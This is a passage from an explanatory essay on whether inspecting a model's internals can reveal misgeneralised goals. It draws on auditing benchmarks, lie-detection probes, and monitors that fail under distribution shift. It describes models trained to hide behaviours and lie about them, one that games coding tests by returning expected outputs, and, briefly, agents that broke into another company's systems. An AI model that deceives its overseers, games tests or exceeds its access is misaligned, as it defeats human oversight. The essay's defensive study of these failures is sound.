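| Conversations | Lower | About 34% either way |
| Documents | Higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Higher | 3.8 points lower |

The direction meant to increase honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, while activation oracles and the direction meant to prompt confessions helped most among the internal tools. Even where internal tools helped most, the best behavioural tool did far better, with a success rate of 86.6%. On the models that were hardest to audit, which had been trained on conversations and were the most resistant to confessing, no internal or behavioural tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

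This is discouraging for the strong form of the fourth premise. Inspection was supposed to help most when a model doesn't reveal its objective, yet the internal tools stopped helping as the models became more resistant. It isn't clear why, since training a model not to say something need not remove that information from its activations. Part of the reason may be that the investigator used the tools badly.

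### Evidence that the investigator does not use

One of the 14 behaviours is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. On one model with this behaviour, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The tool displayed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. These led the investigator to ask about AI policy and eventually to discover that the model opposed regulation of AI but not of other fields.

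If the tool made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 1.5% of the time. That evidence isn't overwhelming, because Sheshadri and colleagues could choose their example from hundreds of pairings of a model with a tool. The course of the investigation is better evidence that the features helped. It also illustrates a modest use of inspection, in which a vague lead suggests a behavioural test that nobody had thought of. But other tools did even better on the same model, with activation oracles leading to success in 14 of 16 attempts and two behavioural tools in 15.

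The investigator failed to follow a similar lead in a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder displayed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, where a tool displays relevant evidence without making the investigator more successful.

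They give two other reasons for the gap. First, the investigator sometimes hardly used a tool. When it had to write its own openings for the model to continue, it didn't use the tool at all in two-thirds of attempts, although the version with an auxiliary model was the best in the study. Second, a tool sometimes distracted the investigator. Models pushed towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, which the investigator then pursued.

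Human auditors have the same difficulty to some extent. In the 2025 game, the model often put atomic numbers and population figures in brackets, and some teams spent time searching them for coded messages. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable investigator might narrow the gap, so their figures depend on Claude Haiku 4.5's ability as well as on the tools.

The success rate matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a wrong objective, and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 47% of wrong objectives, a clean result lowers the chance to 5.6%. If it finds 22%, the average across tools on the hardest models, the chance is still 8%. Both figures would be higher if the audit sometimes raised false alarms. AuditBench can't show how often harmless models would set off false alarms, because every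 model in it has a planted behaviour and the investigator always submits ten guesses.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Developers usually keep a copy of the model from before each stage of training, so auditors may be able to compare versions to see what a stage changed, rather than search the model from scratch. They could find problems this way that nobody had suspected.

Inspecting internal representations has had some success with emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training on bad examples. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that such training activates internal features associated with misaligned characters. Strengthening the most influential of these, a "toxic persona" feature, made models more misaligned, and weakening it made them less so. The feature also distinguished misaligned models from aligned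 ones, sometimes before tests of the models' answers showed anything wrong.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended this to four open models, comparing each before and after harmful fine-tuning. Features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, while features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant became weaker. Changing a single feature could make a previously aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or bring a misaligned model almost back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

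These findings matter for the fourth premise because the researchers did not choose the persona. They trained models on bad examples, and the persona features emerged from the comparison. An inspector could now check the same features in a new model without suspecting a particular problem. But the check would reveal only problems that resemble a villain, so it would miss a scheduling assistant that has a pleasant character but wrongly prefers restaurants. It might also raise false alarms, since a model writing a crime novel can be expected to represent villains.

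Another kind of comparison needs no list of suspicious features. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. To measure this, an investigator runs both versions on N ordinary passages and averages the difference:

δ = (1/N) Σ [a_after(x) − a_before(x)], summed over the passages x

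The investigator then translates δ into words. If the fine-tuning was about baking, many of the words may be about baking, although none of the passages were. An AI investigator that used such differences identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than investigators that could only prompt the model.

An auditor can use this method without a suspicion to test, but it identifies the subject of the training rather than the goal the model learned. In cases of goal misgeneralisation, the developers already know the subject because they chose the training data. Comparing the scheduling assistant with its earlier version would probably yield words such as "restaurant", "table" and "booking", and much the same words if the assistant had learned the intended goal from the same examples. The traces are more useful when an auditor doesn't know what a model was trained on, or when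 some of the data had an influence that the developers overlooked.

### Whether planted objectives are too easy to find

The traces are also the basis for the main objection to all these experiments. If narrow fine-tuning leaves obvious signs, auditors may be detecting that a goal was planted, and a goal that arose gradually from varied training data might leave none. Marks and colleagues accept much of this criticism. Their training documents explicitly described the errors of reward models, and every successful team relied on those documents. By contrast, the scheduling assistant's training data would include no document explaining that it has learned to book restaurants.

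Sheshadri and colleagues provide some evidence for the objection. Models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that had learned from demonstrations. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had lower resistance to confessing, and 22.2% for the hardest. Goal misgeneralisation is more like learning from demonstrations, because the system infers a goal from examples of good behaviour.

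Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, studied the effect of the planting method in more detail. A "model organism" is a model that researchers deliberately give an unwanted behaviour so that they can study that behaviour. They argue that it should also keep the original model's abilities, and that its reasoning and activations should look natural. Many published model organisms don't meet this standard. In one collection, where the models follow hidden rules for decisions such as buying a car, a classifier could easily tell their written reasoning from the original model's.

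Such damaged models were harder to audit with the logit lens. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the car-buying models with a gentler method, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. They also re-examined 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which found that the training method strongly and unpredictably affects what interpretability tools reveal. The logit lens again worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

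Wang and colleagues then planted three medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. They trained many versions and had an AI investigator audit the 163 that showed a bias reliably enough. Among models with the racial bias, those with better medical knowledge had more words related to the bias in their activations (a correlation of 0.49). But among models with the gender bias, those that had kept better conversational abilities had fewer (−0.40). Planting a bias therefore doesn't always make an audit easier. All these results are correlations, so some other effect of the training may explain them.

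The biased medical models also weaken the idea that narrow fine-tuning always leaves a detectable trace. Wang and colleagues applied a version of the comparison from Minder and colleagues to 10,000 web passages, and had another model judge how many of the resulting words related to the planted bias. They found almost none unless the training had also included general conversations. Researchers had trained these models to give only the letter of an answer, which may leave less of a trace than training on thousands of documents about one subject.

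Wang and colleagues also found a simple way to reduce the side effects of planting. If W₀ stands for the original weights and W₁ for the weights after planting, they used a mixture:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

In one model with a bias about patients' age, a mixture with q = 0.8 restored some of the model's medical accuracy without weakening the bias. At q = 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak to count as planted. Such mixtures make audits more realistic in one respect, but somebody still chose the objective and trained the model on it directly.

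Planting an objective is hard to avoid altogether, because grading an audit requires knowing the right answer. The persona features come from models whose broader misbehaviour nobody had specified, but the researchers knew from the models' answers that something was wrong before they looked inside. A stricter test, which none of these studies ran, would start with a model that had learned a wrong goal by accident during training, as confirmed by behavioural tests. Researchers would give auditors this model and a similar one that had learned the intended goal, without telling them which was which.

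## Whether a finding made before deployment holds after it

An auditor can examine the scheduling assistant only on requests from before the pandemic, but the developers need to know how it will treat later ones. The fifth premise is that what inspectors find still holds after the shift and comes in time to change a decision. The findings may not hold, because people learn to interpret activations from examples, and a distribution shift can make those interpretations wrong as well as lead the model to pursue the wrong goal.

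*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, that seemed to track mentions of living rooms. The feature's strength separated English sentences containing the phrase "living room" from other sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On French translations of the sentences, the AUROC fell to 0.64. A further test of the phrase in English and 15 other languages found that the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The network had not changed between the tests. The feature had always tracked an English phrase, but tests on English sentences alone could not have revealed this.

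A finding is safer when inspectors have followed the whole computation from input to action, as the SYMPOL researchers did with their small decision tree, because it then covers every input for as long as the weights stay the same. A probe or a feature's label only summarises how activations behaved on a sample. Suppose someone trains a probe to detect lies, using replies from a model that lies only when the prompt tells it to. The probe may learn to detect the lie, the instruction or a mixture of both. This is the same ambiguity as with the coin and the end wall, but in the probe instead of the agent. If the model later lies without being instructed to, the probe may miss it.

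### Unfamiliar kinds of lie

Many recent measurements concern lies, because researchers can easily get a language model to lie and then check its answer. Lying is different from having a wrong goal, since the scheduling assistant could book restaurants for years without deceiving anyone. But a system that hides its goal from its developers has to deceive them, so a reliable lie detector would help in the most dangerous cases.

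In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes to detect lies in four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training data, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probes received the question, the reply and the activations for the reply, but not the system prompt. With the most data and the fullest access, their AUROC averaged 0.99 on new examples of the same type of lie and 0.67 on other types.

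The size of the drop depended on the kind of lie. The probe's score fell by 0.18 when Llama 3.3 70B claimed the opposite of its established description of itself. It fell by 0.49, to no better than guessing, when the model was under pressure to avoid harm and chose a different answer from its usual one. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to lie, which can affect the activations even if the probe isn't given the instruction's text. That would explain why the drop was smallest for lies about the model itself, since the system prompts for those can also tell the model to lie.

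Adding training data often made the probes worse at detecting new types of lie. Their scores on new types stayed level up to about 560 training transcripts and then fell slightly, while their scores on the familiar type kept rising. A developer who tested the probes only on the familiar type would have missed the decline.

The fall from 0.99 to 0.67 matters more in practice than it may seem. Suppose that the scores of lies and of honest replies both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that their averages are d standard deviations apart. Then

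AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to d = 3.3, and 0.67 to d = 0.6. If the developer sets the threshold so that the probe flags 5% of honest replies, it catches 95% of lies in the first case and only 15% in the second.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on three kinds of deception in Gemma 3 27B and measured each probe's AUROC on all three.

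| Probe trained on | Instructed false answers | Deception in role-play | Answers that contradict the model's own belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed false answers | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Deception in role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| Answers that contradict the model's own belief | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

Every probe had a perfect score, to two decimal places, on the kind of deception it was trained on. A score of 0.147 means that the probe usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones, so an inspector would have done better by reversing its ratings. Retraining the probes on the layers that worked best for the new kind of deception did not improve the scores overall.

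Kumar also examined cases where the model was told to lie but answered correctly anyway. These made up 29% to 41% of the instructed answers labelled as deceptive, and the probes separated them from honest answers just as well as they separated real lies. This supports the suspicion that such probes detect the instruction, although Kumar notes that they might also be detecting an intention to deceive.

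Even a probe that reads the right concept can fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) traces this to networks representing more concepts than they have dimensions, which makes the directions for different concepts overlap. If three concepts have directions 120° apart in a plane, a probe along the first direction reads 1 when only the first concept is present and −1/2 when only one of the others is, so a threshold of 1/4 separates the two cases. But when the first concept appears together with the second at double strength, the probe reads 1 − 2 × 1/2 = 0 and misses the first concept. A wish to see a friend and a wish to avoid infection might each be familiar to the scheduling assistant, but the pandemic combines them. The paper finds that sparse autoencoders also fail on such combinations, whereas sparse coding, which works out the active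 concepts separately for each input, can recover the concepts.

### Lies that come from training

In all these experiments researchers prompted the model to lie, but a hidden goal would come from training. For *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving at the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 models to hold a belief or carry out a behaviour and to deny it when asked. One model assumes that the user is female. It uses feminine forms when translating a sentence about the user's trip to a bakery into French, but says it has no information when the user asks what gender it takes them to be. The researchers kept only the denials in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief, because a model that has merely learned to output a denial isn't lying.

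They tried three detectors that don't read this reasoning. The Apollo probe is trained on true and false statements under instructions to be honest or deceptive. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's activations as it answers yes or no when asked whether it just lied. The third detector uses the probabilities the model gives to each answer on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions that follow the reply. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

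| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Cooney and colleagues trained the detectors afresh on each model, so the failures were not simply the result of moving a detector to a network with different weights. The Did-You-Lie probe seems to have failed because the lies came from training, since its balanced accuracy was still 0.85 when the original models were prompted to keep the same secret about the user's gender. The other two detectors were already close to chance on that prompted version, so they evidently also had trouble with this kind of secret.

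The Apollo probe still tended to score trained lies above honest answers (AUROC 0.75), but its yes-or-no classifications were hardly better than guesses. Applying the threshold therefore discarded much of the remaining information. The researchers had set it so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary conversations. The choice of threshold can also make results misleading on familiar lies. An earlier study had reported that this type of probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers, but the figure fell to 73.2% when Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in the study's calibration code.

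A fourth detector, a separate language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. The researchers had selected lies that the reasoning revealed, which favours this detector. All four detectors did better on prompted lies from more capable models, in tests of 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Nobody has established whether this trend extends to trained lies. The researchers trained these models to imitate prompted behaviour, so they may also be easier or harder to read than a model that became deceptive by accident.

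### Shifts that developers expect

Readings transfer much better when developers know what will change. Kumar had Gemma 3 answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a child and Shakespeare, and ordinary probes on the largest model fell to chance. When he added four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four, the AUROC averaged 0.983. The activations had therefore contained the information, but the original training data was too narrow for the probes to learn to find it. This improvement depended on knowing to vary the style.

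Researchers can also build expectations about what matters into the probe. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) prompted models to adopt contrasting personas and found the main directions in which activations differed between them. Across 10 datasets on behaviours such as deception and sycophancy, probes that used only these directions generalised better than probes that used the full activations.

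Model updates are another predictable change. In four model families, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on a base model and applied them to two successors, one trained to reason and one trained for chat. The direction associated with harmful requests had turned by up to 35°, but the probes ranked requests about as well as before. A direction turned by 35° still has 82% of its length along the old one (the cosine of 35° is 0.82), so this result is less surprising than it may seem. The threshold for flagging requests transferred less well between sets of prompts, and on an independent set the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

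In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe an expected distribution shift. They prepared probes to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Training on long prompts takes a lot of compute, so they trained mostly on prompts of fewer than 10,000 tokens. They then tested the probes on attacks embedded in code, in prompts that could approach a million tokens.

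| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Highest average over a short window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The first probe failed for a simple reason. It calculates a score for each token and averages them:

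score = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ, summed over the n tokens

where xⱼ stands for the activations at token j and w for the probe's weights. If an attack takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, it contributes one part in 9,000 to the average. The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but that wasn't enough. Training it on long prompts as well solved the problem and made training 22 times as expensive. The last probe in the table calculates a weighted average for every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute the attack. It trained only on short prompts.

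Kramár and colleagues could design this probe because they knew that users would send long prompts and understood why averaging would fail. The probe did much worse on shifts they hadn't designed it to handle, missing 26.25% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42.46% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

### Cues that nobody suspected

For goal misgeneralisation, the more important case is an unexpected shift involving a proxy that nobody has thought of. Researchers studied this problem in image classifiers before the current work on language models. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. The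 paper examines whether the usual methods for explaining a network's decisions would reveal this reliance.

Researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, adding a visual cue (a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to one class of images. To check whether a network had learned the cue, they added it to images from other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did. They then tried three types of explanation. One highlights the parts of an image that influence the answer, another measures how much the answer depends on a concept the user names, and the third ranks the training images by their influence.

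When the user already knew the cue, the first two types of method could confirm that a network relied on a visible cue, such as the tag, but were less effective for the blurred background. When the user didn't know the cue and had only images without it, none of the methods could conclusively distinguish the faulty networks from the normal ones. The highlighting methods also gave false alarms on networks that ignored the cue. In a separate test, 200 people judged whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. No method helped the people who hadn't been warned about possible cues. Among those who had, only the method based on named concepts helped, and only for visible cues.

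These results concern older methods and image classifiers, and part of the test differed from the usual case of goal misgeneralisation. The explanations came from images without the cue, whereas a proxy such as the restaurant is present in nearly all the familiar inputs. An explanation could highlight the restaurant in every one of Alice's bookings and still look normal to someone who didn't already suspect the proxy. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion. It compared explanations from networks with and without a spurious cue, and argued that some methods may be able to reveal a cue the user doesn't know about.

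Kantamneni and colleagues later used a language model's internal features to find an unsuspected cue in a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT. They looked for the features that best distinguished the two groups. One had an AUROC of 0.82 but was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. When they checked the texts, they found that ChatGPT's more often ended in a full stop and people's more often ended in a space. A detector trained on this collection could rely on the last character and fail on texts formatted differently. Inspecting the features revealed this risk before any such failure occurred.

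An ordinary probe could have revealed the cue without a sparse autoencoder, since it too was most active on punctuation when run over 2.8 million tokens of general text. In eight tests of distribution shift, with changed inputs such as translated sentences or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, probes that used the autoencoder's features generally did worse than ordinary ones. Removing features that looked irrelevant helped in two of the three cases examined, but only slightly, so the relevant features must have failed to transfer.

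The punctuation cue was a flaw in a dataset and was easy to recognise as irrelevant once seen. A model's wrong goal may be harder to recognise. In AuditBench, an AI investigator often failed to follow up relevant features even when its tools displayed them.

### What a verdict is worth

Imperfect readings can still be useful, and how useful depends on how common wrong goals are. Suppose that 1 model in 50 has a wrong goal, and that inspection catches half of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 1,000 models, 20 have a wrong goal, of which inspectors flag 10 and clear 10. Of the other 980, they flag 49 and clear 931. Then

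P(wrong goal | flagged) = 10 / (10 + 49) ≈ 17%

P(wrong goal | cleared) = 10 / (10 + 931) ≈ 1.1%

If inspection flags a model, the chance that it has a wrong goal rises from 2% to 17%, which is a good reason to run more tests but not to scrap it. A clean result lowers the chance only from 2% to about 1%. For a clean result to lower it to 0.1%, inspection would have to catch about 95% of wrong goals.

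These figures depend on the inspection working as well on the model's future behaviour as it did when the inspectors measured its accuracy. The table shows what happens if it doesn't. The second row uses the 15% detection rate that corresponds to an AUROC of 0.67, and the third uses a false-alarm rate of 35%, about the middle of the range for harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Those rates apply to single replies and prompts, so they are only illustrative for whole models.

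| Wrong goals caught | Good models flagged | Chance of a wrong goal if flagged | Chance if cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 17% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 5% | 6% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 35% | 3% | 1.5% |

In the second row, a clean result is almost uninformative. The developers would have no warning of this, because the accuracy they measured on familiar cases would still be the figure in the first row.

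A second inspection could help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first's. At the original rates, a model that both inspections flagged would then have a 67% chance of having a wrong goal. But training another probe isn't enough to make the errors independent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), which studied whether a model's activations reveal that a question is answerable, found that linear probes from different training runs were very similar to each other. Sparse autoencoder features resembled the probes only slightly and each other even less, so they might make different mistakes. But they were less accurate on familiar data, at about 80% compared with 90% for the probes, and only a few matched the probes on some of the new datasets.

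Inspectors may also find nothing wrong because they looked for the wrong mechanism. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher at the non-profit FAR.AI, had hoped to catch scheming by finding the part of a network that scores possible futures and picks the best. He thought inspectors might recognise such a comparison without understanding how the network represents the futures. In a 2025 interview with the podcast AXRP, he said he had become less sure, because an AI might do whatever seems aligned at the moment, without predicting much. An inspection that found no planning machinery would then wrongly clear that AI.

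Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors, which require very different levels of accuracy. The strong hope is that detectors will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that there is at least a 95% chance the model does not believe it has a certain goal. The weak hope is that detectors will contribute to a wider audit, where even a signal that only correlates with lying can suggest what to test next. The researchers consider the strong hope far out of reach with current methods and the weak one plausible.

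The arithmetic supports them. A developer who starts with a 50% chance of a wrong goal, and whose inspection has the original rates, would still put the chance at 34% after a clean result. The weak hope requires much less, and it also has an advantage for goals that involve no deception. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model may have a wrong goal without being aware enough of it to report it honestly, so even a perfect lie detector would find nothing wrong with it.

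### In time to change a decision

One response to the problem of transfer is to keep reading the activations after release. The model computes them anyway, so a probe adds little to the cost of running it. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes make about as few errors as a separate language model that checks each prompt, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The best results came from letting the probe decide the clear cases and pass the prompts it was unsure about, roughly 8%, to the language model. Their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind has since deployed in public versions of Gemini.

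Here a developer uses internal readings in a released product to detect what a user is asking for. The argument needs them for a different purpose, to identify which goal Gemini learned. The developers could train their probes on labelled examples of attacks, but nobody has labelled examples of a wrong goal that they don't suspect. The developers also didn't need to show by intervention that Gemini itself uses the information, since a probe that reliably detects attacks is useful either way. That step would be essential for a claim about the model's own goal.

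A monitor also only has to assess the input that has just arrived, whereas an inspector before release has to predict how the model will behave on inputs that don't exist yet. The monitor still has to assess unfamiliar inputs correctly, and there may be little time to act on its warning. If the system can do irreversible harm in a single step, the monitor has to block that step automatically, so false alarms will interrupt legitimate work.

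Retraining a system in response to a finding may also make later inspections less reliable. Shah and colleagues noted in 2022 that training a model against an internal detector may produce a model that the detector misses.

Inspection after an incident can't prevent the harm already done, though it might help with the next model if the inspectors have enough access. Goyal and colleagues found that, for lies of a familiar type, probes with access to a single hidden layer and 100 transcripts had an average AUROC of 0.92, against 0.90 for probes with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. But companies resist giving such access, partly to protect trade secrets. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, they had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove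 non-public information from their report. They also could not query the main model involved, so they could not run it on new inputs and examine its activations for evidence of its goal.
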